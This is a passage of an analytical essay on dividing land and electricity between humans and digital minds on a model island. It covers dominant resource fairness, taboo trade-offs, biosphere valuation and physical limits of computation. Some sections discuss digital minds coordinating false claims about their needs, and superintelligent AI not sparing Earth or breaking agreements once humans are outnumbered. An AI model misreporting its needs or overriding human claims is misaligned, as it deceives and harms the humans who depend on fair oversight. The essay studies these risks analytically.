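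People can also gain by misstating their needs in a market with equal incomes. In the example with 9 processors, Bob would get 55% of the processors if he reported his needs truthfully, but 60% if he pretended to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1. With equal dominant shares, he would get two thirds either way.

If every digital mind on the island falsely claims to need 0.4 hectares per standard life and leaves that land empty, land is no longer in surplus and its price rises from zero to 1 kilowatt per hectare. Each digital mind's starting land is now worth something, so its standard lives rise from 0.75 to 0.83, while a human's fall from 1.5 to 1.33. A single liar among two hundred islanders would hardly change the price, but one developer might run all hundred digital minds and could easily have them make the same claim at once. With equal dominant shares, the claim would gain them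 nothing, because each would still receive 1.8 kilowatts.

Parkes and colleagues prove that this holds for groups in general. Under dominant resource fairness, no group can lie in a way that makes every member better off. But when some users have no need for a particular resource, one user can sometimes lie to help another without losing anything herself. In an example with five users, the liar pretends to need a third resource, which then runs out earlier. A rival who needs it stops receiving resources at that point, and the liar's partner takes what the rival would have used. The partner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the liar keeps 1/3. Selfish users have no reason to do this, but copies of the same digital mind might want to help each other.

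A developer could also change its digital minds' actual needs instead of lying about them. If it rebuilt them to need 4 kilowatts per standard life instead of 2, their dominant shares would stay at 0.6% and they would still receive 1.8 kilowatts each. Equal dominant shares therefore don't reward the developer for this change, as payments indexed to each mind's needs would, but they also give no extra help to a mind that has high needs through no fault of its own.

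Digital minds do gain by copying themselves, as they did with equal money incomes. If each of the 100 digital minds makes one copy, the dominant share falls to 0.375% and humans drop to 0.75 standard lives. Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to users with different weights, based on what each contributed to the pool. If every original had to split its weight with its copy, humans would keep their 1.2 standard lives and each copy would have 0.9 kilowatts.

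### Needs that are zero, flexible or all-or-nothing

The extended rule treats a need of zero very differently from a tiny one. Suppose only ten digital minds live on the island with the 100 humans. Dominant shares rise together until all the land is in use, at 1%. Each human then has 1 hectare and 2 kilowatts, each digital mind has 3 kilowatts, and 70 kilowatts are left. Digital minds need no land, so they share the remainder in a second round and end up with 10 kilowatts each. If every digital mind needed one square metre for its server, they would all stop at 3 kilowatts when the land ran out, and the 70 kilowatts would go unused.

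Substitution between resources causes another difficulty, because the four properties depend on users needing resources in fixed proportions. Humans can replace fields with indoor farms if they have enough power, and a digital mind may be able to save processing by using more memory. *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair* models users who can do the same task with different sets of resources. It studies two ways of sharing resources among them, one from bargaining theory and one that gives priority to whoever has least. With substitution, a human's dominant resource would depend on how she gets her food, and a cheaper indoor farm could change it from land to electricity.

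Parkes and colleagues show that when dominant shares are equal, their sum can also be low, barely more than 1/m of the largest possible with m resources. This happens when a few users each need a different single resource and many others need every resource. Giving each single-resource user all of the resource they need would produce the largest sum, but the rule gives most of the pool to the others. Parkes and colleagues also prove that any rule with even one of three properties (the sharing guarantee, no envy or strategy-proofness) can do as badly. Adding up dominant shares assumes that they are comparable amounts of welfare, but the rule itself does not need this assumption.

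If we add up standard lives instead, equal dominant shares on the island give a total of 210. The largest possible total is 250, with 2.0 for each human and 0.5 for each digital mind, because a kilowatt supports one human but only half a digital mind. As long as there is spare land and electricity is scarce, human lives therefore take fewer scarce resources to support, whereas arguments for giving most resources to digital minds usually assume that digital lives take few.

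So far, nine tenths of a standard life has counted as nine tenths as good as a whole one. Parkes and colleagues consider a case in which part of a task is worth nothing. With 1.8 kilowatts, a digital mind might run at 90% of its full speed, or it might not run at all. If it can't run, equal dominant shares keep 100 humans alive but run no digital minds, even though the digital minds receive 180 of the dam's 300 kilowatts.

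One rule proposed for such cases, Sequential Minmax, hands out whole bundles one at a time, each time choosing the recipient that keeps the largest dominant share anyone holds as small as possible. On the island, each human first receives one standard life, which takes 0.5% of the land. A second life would bring a human's dominant share to 1%, whereas a first life would bring a digital mind's to only 0.67%, so the digital minds come next. The power runs out once each of them has one standard life, leaving everyone with exactly one.

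The new rule is efficient and keeps the sharing guarantee. It also limits envy: if one party envies another, removing one of the envious party's bundles from the other's holding would end the envy. But the rule is no longer strategy-proof, and Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule for indivisible tasks can be efficient, keep the sharing guarantee and be strategy-proof. Suppose two users each need slightly more than half of a resource. An efficient rule serves one and leaves the other with nothing. The loser can then claim to need exactly half. The sharing guarantee now entitles her to that half, and since the remainder is too little for her rival, an efficient rule gives her that too.

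### The vita

An online proposal for measuring human living standards uses a fixed bundle as its unit. One vita (Latin for "life") is a year's supply of energy, clean water, protein, transport, climate-controlled indoor space, compute, communications bandwidth and durable goods, at the level well-off coastal Americans had in 2025. The scarcest item determines how many vitae a society can provide. The proposer roughly estimates that the world has 0.3 vitae per person. The purpose is to find out whether there is enough for everyone, which employment figures and national income cannot show.

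Because the vita depends on the scarcest item, a surplus of compute can't offset a shortage of housing. This is an advantage over money and energy totals, which add everything together. But readers of the proposal objected that the bundle suits only some lives, since people who want to live off the grid have little use for bandwidth and much of the world has little need for climate control. Arneson's dilemma came up again when one reader asked whether a vita is the same for everybody or means whatever each person needs for a good life. If it means the latter, the reader suggested, a basic income might do just as well.

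The proposal was about humans, and its bundle would suit digital minds even less well. Protein is useless to them, and they might need far more compute than any human. An official on the island could try to be fair by defining one vita as enough of everything for either kind of mind, which would be half a hectare and 2 kilowatts. The dam can power only 150 of these bundles for 200 inhabitants, or 0.75 each, so the official would report a shortage even though the island can keep everyone at the basic standard.

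Handing out the bundles would make the shortage real. If everyone received three quarters of a vita and couldn't trade, each human would have 0.375 hectares and 1.5 kilowatts, which is enough land for only 0.75 of a standard life and twice the power they could use. Each digital mind would also have 0.75 of a standard life, plus land it couldn't use. Dividing data centers into slots wasted processors and memory in the same way. Yet everyone had a full standard life when Pazner and Schmeidler's method used half a hectare and 2 kilowatts as the reference bundle. The method uses the bundle only to compare the inhabitants, so humans can hold the land and leave the digital minds the power that rationing would waste.

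## Refusing to trade some things against compute

An official can use dominant shares or a reference bundle to divide the island's land and power, but neither method would stop the islanders from covering their last forest with solar panels. Many people would refuse that trade even if everyone got a fair share of the electricity. Some think no scale can measure a forest against compute. Others think neither the forest nor the compute is better than the other, or that the forest has a price but nobody should sell it. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, and each calls for a different rule.

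### No common scale, no ranking or no sale

Two goods are incommensurable if no single scale of value measures both. People can still rank such goods. Someone may be sure a clean river is better than a faster chip without being able to say whether it is twice or fifty times as good. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves it for pairs in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

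The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. His example was a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither career looks better. If the two were equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to, so they can't be equal. An islander could apply the same reasoning to a forest and a data center for digital minds. If she can't rank them, and adding a spare battery to the data center doesn't help her decide, then she doesn't regard them as equal.

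Philosophers disagree about what follows. Some hold that the forest and the data center are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incomparability from parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On her argument for parity, if the forest lost one tree at a time until only a sapling remained, the sapling would clearly be worth less than the data center, and therefore comparable with it. Losing one tree seems too small a change to make two comparable things incomparable, so the whole forest must also be comparable with the data center. Because it is neither better, worse nor equal, Chang would describe the two as on a par. John Broome instead explains such cases by vagueness, since "at least as good as" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Others suggest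 that one option is better but we don't know enough to tell which.

An official can still make a defensible choice between options on a par, since according to Amartya Sen a justified choice need only be no worse than the alternatives. But a series of such choices can leave the government worse off. Suppose it considers a certain data center on a par with both a 50-hectare forest and a 45-hectare one. It could swap the larger forest for the data center one year and the data center for a neighbour's 45-hectare forest the next. Each swap is defensible, but together they lose five hectares without gaining anything in return. Broome sees nothing irrational in this if the government disowns its earlier choice, though the five hectares would still be lost. Anyone who thinks land and compute are on a par therefore has a reason to make such choices rarely and stick to them.

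People can believe that nobody should sell a thing without having any theory of scales. Where ballots aren't secret, votes can have a market price that may accurately reflect what they are worth to the buyers, but most countries still ban buying and selling them. If the islanders believe that nobody should sell their forest, the official should remove it from the common pool before dividing anything.

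### Refusal as part of valuing something

Raz also argued that refusing to put a price on some goods is part of having them. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz claimed that someone willing to weigh companionship against money has made herself incapable of that companionship, though the different kind of life she has chosen may be a good one. He did not think people's indignation shows that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason.

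Chang rejects this argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, partly because it makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This objection matters more when the parties are as different as humans and digital minds. Suppose the island's humans have a tradition of never selling their ancestors' fields. A digital mind that has never taken part in that tradition could fairly ask why it should go short of power for the sake of a relationship it doesn't have. Digital minds might also refuse some trades themselves. One might regard an offer of extra electricity for deleting its memories of a friend much as a human regards the offer to leave a spouse. Humans who expect others to respect their refusals would then have to respect that one too.

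The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a more practical reason for not comparing some goods, which is that the comparison may serve no purpose. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily think about what she owes her mother and her friend, without trying to measure their overall value. Chang answers that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. An official with 300 kilowatts to distribute has to make such comparisons.

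In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer listed "blocked exchanges", things that money should not buy. They include people, votes, criminal justice and exemption from military service. These exchanges are possible. During the American Civil War, for example, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to stay at home. Walzer accepts money as a way to distribute goods such as shoes, but he objects to it also deciding who has power, honour or safety, because inequality in one sphere of life then spreads to all the others.

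Walzer also blocks "desperate exchanges", such as accepting dangerous work for very low pay because the alternative is hunger. On the island, when digital minds owned the land and humans owned the dam, each human had enough for only 0.015 standard lives. A starving human would sell her vote or her say over the dam for a few months' food, and the digital minds would gain political control through a trade that both sides accepted. Blocking that sale protects her political position but doesn't feed her, so Walzer paired blocked exchanges with a duty to provide for basic needs.

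### What the taboo experiments found

People often react to such trades with anger rather than calculation. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, note that being asked what their children are worth in money offends people morally and doesn't just confuse them. On their theory, people manage different relationships by different rules. Families share, armies rank their members, elections count everyone equally, and shops charge prices. A trade-off is taboo when someone applies the rules of a shop to one of the other relationships.

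Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested the theory on students from campus political groups, 90 of whom they could classify as libertarian, conservative, liberal or Marxist. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The twelve libertarians, however, were hardly bothered by the taboo purchases. The group was small, but the result suggests that what counts as taboo depends partly on political outlook.

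In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the hospital had one liver for two dying boys. The director either found the choice easy and decided quickly, or found it hard and decided slowly.

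| | Outrage if the choice was quick and easy | Outrage if it was slow and hard |
|---|---|---|
| Money against a life (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life against another (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers thought worse of a director who agonised over choosing between money and a life, but better of one who agonised over choosing between two lives. The harshest rating, 5.71, went to the director who thought for a long time and then kept the money. The experiment always varied the speed and difficulty of the decision together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

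Later studies have repeated parts of this pattern. Psychologists in Zurich asked 84 students to make such choices themselves. The students rated tragic choices the hardest (5.25 out of 7), followed by ordinary choices (2.89) and taboo ones (2.34). *The study of the influence of sacred ethical values on decision making* also found that tragic choices were the hardest for 288 students in Iran, but that taboo choices were no easier than ordinary ones. The evidence that tragic choices are hard is therefore stronger than the evidence that taboo choices are easy.

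Tetlock and colleagues also found that thinking about taboo trades made people more willing to volunteer for a related good cause, as if to cleanse themselves. Stikvoort, Lindahl and Daw tested this with trades of nature against money in *Thou shalt not sell nature* (2016), and found that thinking about such trades affected real donations to an environmental cause but not hypothetical ones. Questionnaires alone may therefore miss some effects of these taboos.

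These experiments suggest how people might respond to trades between land and digital minds. Someone who thinks a data center contains only machines will see a proposal to clear a forest for it as a taboo trade of nature for money. Someone who believes that digital minds live there may see a tragic choice, with lives on both sides. The first person would consider an official's immediate refusal to clear the forest principled and a year-long inquiry shameful, while the second would consider the refusal callous and the inquiry conscientious.

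Anger is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, found that disapproval of such trades is better understood as an attitude than as an economic valuation, even when people express it in dollars. If islanders say in a survey that they would demand a billion dollars for a hectare of forest, they may only be expressing a strong objection to selling it.

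### Pricing the biosphere

Earth's biosphere is the largest thing that people might refuse to trade for compute. In 1997 the ecologist Robert Costanza and twelve colleagues tried to put a value on it in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They used published estimates for 17 services, including pollination and flood control, to work out values per hectare for 16 types of environment, then multiplied by the area of each type and added the results. The total was between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion. World income was then about $18 trillion a year.

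Economists objected to the multiplication. A value per hectare measures how much people would lose if one hectare disappeared and the rest remained. Each remaining hectare becomes more valuable as an ecosystem shrinks, just as a person would pay little for an extra litre of water today but almost anything for the last litre in a desert. Multiplying the value of one hectare by the number of hectares therefore doesn't give the value of the whole. The economist Michael Toman called the total "a serious underestimate of infinity". Others pointed out that people with a total income of $18 trillion a year couldn't pay $33 trillion a year. Costanza and colleagues had presented the figure as a rough minimum, to show that markets were leaving out something very large.

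A price also protects nature only if it is high enough. The 1997 study valued a hectare of tropical forest at about $2,000 a year, and a hectare of estuary, the most valuable type, at about $23,000. On the island, a hectare of panels yields 400 kilowatts, or 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $175,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of building the panels. Even allowing for inflation since the 1990s, a buyer who paid these prices could profit from clearing the forest or filling in the estuary.

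Describing nature in monetary terms may also weaken people's other reasons for protecting it. In an experiment about hydropower dams in the Bolivian Amazon, participants decided against building the dams less often when they read about conservation in economic terms with monetary values. This happened when the figures showed that a dam would be profitable even after counting the environmental costs, so the figures may simply have persuaded some participants.

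*The Economics of Biodiversity*, the economist Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury, uses prices more selectively. It treats nature as an asset, alongside made capital, such as roads and machines, and human capital, such as education. Between 1992 and 2014, made capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13%, but natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Dasgupta considers prices useful for decisions about a particular wetland or fishery, but he thinks pricing the biosphere as a whole makes no sense, because nobody would be left to spend the money if humanity sold what keeps it alive.

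### Whether machines can replace nature

How much the fall in natural capital matters depends on whether made capital can replace it. Economists who think it usually can, such as Robert Solow, support "weak sustainability", which requires only that the total value of all capital doesn't fall. A country may then use up its oil if it invests the proceeds in enough machines and schools. Supporters of "strong sustainability", such as the economist Herman Daly, want natural capital maintained separately. Daly's standard example was fishing, where the number of boats limits the catch when fish are plentiful, but adding boats doesn't help once the fish are gone.

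The disagreement can be put in two formulas, with K for made capital, N for natural capital and Y for output:

Y = √(KN)  or  Y = KN/(K + N)

Under the formula on the left, a country that loses 99% of its natural capital can keep its output the same with a hundred times as much made capital. Under the formula on the right, output is always less than N, no matter how many machines the country builds. When nature is plentiful, both formulas fit about equally well, so past growth is only weak evidence about which applies after a large loss.

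Digital minds complicate this argument, because machines may replace nature more easily for them than for humans. A digital mind needs chips, power and cooling, and a factory with enough energy might supply all of these even if no living forests remained. Humans need food, and could replace fields with indoor farms only by using far more electricity. Wild animals have no substitute for their habitat. An official who assumes that machines can replace nature is therefore making an assumption that fits digital minds much better than humans, and fits other species least.

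### Prices, limits and the land ban

Economists make a strong case that every budget implies prices, even when people refuse to set them. If a government spends $1 million to save one hectare of forest and refuses to spend $10,000 to save another just like it, it has valued the first at $1 million or more and the second at less than $10,000. At the lower price, the same $1 million could have saved a hundred hectares. Refusing to look at the prices doesn't avoid the trade-off, and it can harm what people wanted to protect. Similarly, *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) found that people spend more when they avoid weighing money against their loved ones, because they don't look for cheaper options or ask for a lower price.

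The reply shows that choices reveal rates of exchange, but not that anyone should be able to trade at those rates. Suppose the island charges 500 kilowatts for every hectare of forest covered with panels. Nobody builds while a hectare of panels yields 400 kilowatts. When better panels yield 800, builders can pay the charge and keep 300, so the forest disappears. A legal limit on panels would have protected the forest at either yield, because it caps how much can be covered no matter how much builders can pay. This matters particularly with digital minds, because improving technology keeps raising what their side can pay.

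In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator who is unsure about costs should limit the use of something rather than put a price on it. A limit is better if damage rises steeply with use, because a price set slightly too low could then cause a disaster, but a price is better if damage rises gently and a strict limit could be very costly to obey. If a biosphere can collapse after losing too much land, the case for a limit is strong near the point of collapse and much weaker when there is plenty of land to spare. The philosopher James Griffin described values with the same structure, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with measuring both goods on one scale, so a person can accept such limits without believing that forests and compute are incommensurable.

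But limits can mean giving up a great deal. On the island, the ban on panels raises humans from about 1.0 standard lives to 1.5 but cuts digital minds from about 100.8 to 0.75. At the margin, each hectare the ban protects could have supplied 200 digital standard lives.

The ban is only one possible limit. In the table below, everyone owns an equal share of the farmland and of all the electricity, including any from panels, and may then trade.

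| Rule | Hectares of panels | Hectares unused | Standard lives per human | Standard lives per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panels | 0 | 25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| One hectare of panels | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 2.5 |
| One hectare of panels and a 25-hectare reserve | 1 | 25 | 1.48 | 2.8 |
| Ten hectares of panels | 10 | 0 | 1.8 | 20.6 |
| No limit | about 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 100.8 |

Allowing one hectare of panels makes both humans and digital minds better off than a complete ban, because humans were short of power too. But with more electricity, humans farm everything that isn't under panels, including land that the ban left empty only because nobody had the power to farm it. If the islanders want to keep 25 hectares wild, they need a rule protecting those hectares. They can then allow one hectare of panels elsewhere, in which case each human loses 0.02 standard lives and each digital mind gains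 about two.

Even under a complete ban, the island could keep the digital minds at the basic standard by dropping the equal-income market and giving everyone exactly one standard life from the dam. If it keeps the market, the digital minds are 50 kilowatts short in total, which panels on an eighth of a hectare could supply. An islander who considers every square metre of land sacred has to explain why protecting such a small area justifies leaving a hundred minds below the basic standard.

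### Choosing without a single unit

The table illustrates another way of comparing options. Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill argued in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (1998) that people can choose rationally between environmental plans without converting everything into money or energy. They distinguished strong comparability, where a single term such as "value" ranks every option, from weak comparability, where values conflict and no single term ranks the options, but people can still give good reasons for a choice.

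In practice, this means scoring each plan on several criteria and leaving the scores in their own units. On the island the criteria might be unused land, human standard lives and digital standard lives. The islanders would first discard any plan that another plan beats on at least one criterion and at least matches on the rest, then argue about the plans that remain. None of the five plans in the table drops out, but the comparison shows what the islanders must argue about. An islander who prefers the complete ban to the plan with a reserve can't cite unused land as a reason, since both leave 25 hectares unused. She has to claim that 0.02 standard lives for each human matter more than two for each digital mind.

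Critics of this approach point out that it often leaves the hard decision to be made some other way. Adding criteria also makes it less likely that any plan drops out, and whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the result. If the island's list had no column for digital minds, the islanders would discard the plan with one hectare of panels and a reserve, because it would lose to the complete ban. Martinez-Alier and his colleagues did not want to settle the final choice by formula, so they would accept the need for judgement. Omitting a column is a more serious problem, because the people left out may be unable to object.

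### Whether sparing Earth would be cheap

If digital minds eventually use resources throughout the solar system, refusing to trade Earth for compute might deprive them of very little. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the light.

Shulman and Bostrom make a more general argument of this kind for giving 99.99% of resources to highly efficient digital minds and 0.01% to humans. By a standard that counts only total welfare, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By an ordinary human standard, they think it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything. People who are unsure which standard is right, or two sides that want to avoid a conflict, could therefore agree on the split in advance.

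The argument depends on an enormous total. With 0.01% of the Sun's output, each of eight billion people would have almost 5 terawatts, which would make them all rich. The same percentage of the island's 40,300 kilowatts is only 4 kilowatts. Its hundred humans would have about 2% of one standard life between them, and they would all die.

Whether sparing Earth would give up only a negligible share of resources also depends on whether energy or matter runs short first. If humans received 0.01% of the Sun's light, they would have about 220,000 times as much as Earth receives. But Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, which is more than twenty times a 0.01% share of planetary matter. It also makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, the most convenient source of metal and silicon.

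In 2024 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepts that Earth's sunlight is a tiny fraction of the total, but denies that this gives a superintelligence any reason to leave it alone. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, but a stranger who asks him for $77 shouldn't expect to get it. Arnault might pay $77 for something he wanted, but his wealth would explain very little of why he paid.

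Yudkowsky also doesn't think humans could rely on buying the sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that humans could earn more with the sunlight than the superintelligence could earn by taking it. He compares humans to horses, whose work did not always pay for their hay once people had cars. He adds that human bodies need only about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence that cared only about keeping humans alive could therefore do so without sparing the biosphere, and one that cared about neither humans nor the biosphere would not save either.

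Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, questioned the comparison with Arnault. One noted that he had given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another thought humans would be asking to keep something they already had, like the founder of a small company who asks for a pension after Arnault takes it over. Several mentioned AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument, which Shulman largely accepts, that an AI might care slightly about humans, and that this could be enough for it to spare them when doing so would take so few resources.

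Others replied that an AI that cares a little about humans may not care enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to give up a dollar's worth of resources per human when the true cost is much higher. Humans would also have to compete for its charity with others, including earlier AI systems that might each want a planet of their own. Another worry was that an AI could care about some distorted version of humans and preserve that instead.

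Yudkowsky's objection does not refute Shulman and Bostrom, because they ask which division could satisfy two moral standards, while he predicts what an AI with neither standard would do. A compromise that requires giving up little is easier to accept for anyone who already has some reason to want it. Shulman and Bostrom think describing a good division is easy compared with stopping one side from breaking the agreement later, when humans may be far outnumbered.

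Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement. Many people already accept the cost of protecting minorities with expensive needs, and their examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing minds to accept having only a small claim to Earth is morally questionable. People would be uneasy about a plan to edit children's genes so that they never wanted their grandparents' land.

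### When a refusal is really a price

Refusing to sell something can look the same as holding out for a better offer. Suppose two towns vote against data centers. The first objects to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and may change its mind if the developer pays for new power lines, recycles cooling water and uses cleaner generators. The second considers its land not for sale, so it would reject any offer, and would probably resent a generous one more than a small one. The difference between the towns would appear only after the vote, when the developer offered more money.

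## How little matter and energy a mind could need

When people refuse to trade a forest for compute, the loss to digital minds depends on how much power and matter those minds need. On the island each one needs 2 kilowatts, roughly what a single AI accelerator draws today. Future hardware may need far less, but physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information and a maximum on the computing a given amount of matter can do. If these limits were close to what today's hardware achieves, an official could use them to cap what a digital mind may claim.

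### What one kilogram could compute

To carry out an operation, a computer must change its physical state to one that a measurement can distinguish from the old state with certainty. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that the system's energy sets a minimum time for this change.

In quantum mechanics a system can occupy several energy levels at once. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability of finding it in level n, and E<sub>n</sub> that level's energy above the lowest one. After a time t, a measurement can tell the system's state from its starting state with certainty only if

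Σ p<sub>n</sub> cos(2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h) = 0  and  Σ p<sub>n</sub> sin(2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h) = 0

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting 2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h for x and averaging over the levels makes the sine terms add up to zero, and the average of the E<sub>n</sub> is the system's average energy E. This leaves

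0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E

A system with more energy can therefore change faster. It can make up to 4E/h changes a second if it flips back and forth between two states, and up to half as many if it runs through a long series of different states. At the slower rate, adding one joule to a computer allows at most about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> more operations a second.

Memory has its own limit, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981. A region of finite size and energy has only a finite number of states that a measurement could tell apart, so it can hold only a finite number of bits. For a region of radius R that contains energy E, the number of bits I obeys

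I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that this allows a proton 44 bits and a hydrogen atom about 4 million.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied limits of this kind to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, about the size of a laptop. If all its mass became energy, it would have 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. At the limit of 4E/h changes a second, it could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change this total, because each processor's maximum speed is proportional to its share of the energy.

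Bekenstein's bound would allow this computer about 10<sup>42</sup> bits of memory. Lloyd used a stricter method, counting the states available to a litre of pure radiation with the same energy, and got 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. The radiation would have a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the working computer to a thermonuclear explosion.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. The paper describes a quantum system that performs a long series of operations in roughly the minimum time for flipping one bit. The system occupies many successive stages of the calculation at once, so it passes through only a few fully distinguishable states however many operations it performs. The steps have a definite order, although the timing of each is very uncertain. Deriving a speed limit for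 computing requires additional assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

Even without the loophole, these limits are too loose to constrain anyone's claim. If a digital mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could run 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> such minds.

### Heat, distance and materials

Practical limits apply much earlier. Every computer makes errors and has to push the resulting disorder into its surroundings. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram computer would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

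Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary atoms, each storing one bit in its nucleus, could perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Large computers have more trouble with heat than small ones, because they produce it throughout their volume but lose it only through their surface. For a sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre and cools by radiation alone, the two balance when

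(4/3)πR<sup>3</sup>P = 4πR<sup>2</sup>σT<sup>4</sup>, so R = 3σT<sup>4</sup>/P

where T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by Sandberg, applies this to a solid ball of processors that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre. Even at 3,600 kelvin, about the highest temperature that molecular matter can survive, the ball could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. A chip that has to stay at 360 kelvin could have a radius of only 0.03 millimetres, since a tenth of the temperature means a ten-thousandth of the radiation.

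Data centers avoid this limit by pumping liquid past their chips, but the pipes take up space. In Sandberg's model, a sphere one kilometer in radius with circuits that use less power has less than 1% of its volume left for computing.

How far a mind can spread out depends on how fast it runs, because no signal travels faster than light. Sandberg reasons that the human mind acts as a whole over a tenth of a second or more, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A humanlike mind running at normal speed could therefore spread over about that distance before delays forced it to slow down. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within about 30 metres.

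Chemistry sets further limits. Sandberg cites an estimate that a molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per cubic centimetre. Molecular parts can't switch much faster than 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, because the energy involved would break their chemical bonds. A solid diamond sphere with a radius much above 9,760 kilometres would be crushed in the interior by its own weight.

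Sandberg sketches a computer that stays within all these limits. It is a sphere of nearly solid diamond, 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as massive as Earth. Most of it is wiring, and the processors are in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick. At 4 kelvin it would perform around 10<sup>49</sup> operations a second and give off 10 gigawatts of heat, about as much power as ten large power stations produce. But at that temperature 10 gigawatts is enough to erase only 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits a second, so no more than about one operation in 10<sup>16</sup> could erase a bit.

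### How far ordinary chips can improve

Present chips, by contrast, turn a transistor's stored energy into heat nearly every time it switches. Most of their energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient such chips could become. It assumes that an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation, and combines this with the smallest plausible values for the energy per switch, the length of the wires and the voltage.

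The central estimate of the efficiency limit for ordinary chips is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023. NVIDIA's current Rubin chip performs up to 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> of these operations per joule, so by this estimate ordinary chips can still become about 170 times more efficient.

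A digital mind that needs 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations a second would use 36 watts on Rubin chips at full efficiency, and 0.2 watts on the best ordinary chips that Ho and colleagues expect. If each operation erased just one bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle would allow

10<sup>15</sup> × 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> = 2.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> watts

or about 3 microwatts. The 2 kilowatts that keep one digital mind running on the island could then run about 700 million.

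They would need very little matter too. Suppose each mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory, about as much as 430 Rubin chips hold. At ten atoms per bit, it would fit in a cube 0.06 millimetres wide and weigh less than a millionth of a gram. All 700 million memories would fit in a block the size of a small cup. If the block also produced the full 2 kilowatts of heat and could only radiate it away, its surface would reach about 1,200 kelvin. Erasing a bit takes four times as much energy at that temperature as at room temperature, so it would be more efficient to spread the block into a thin sheet or pump coolant through it.

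### Using more matter to save energy

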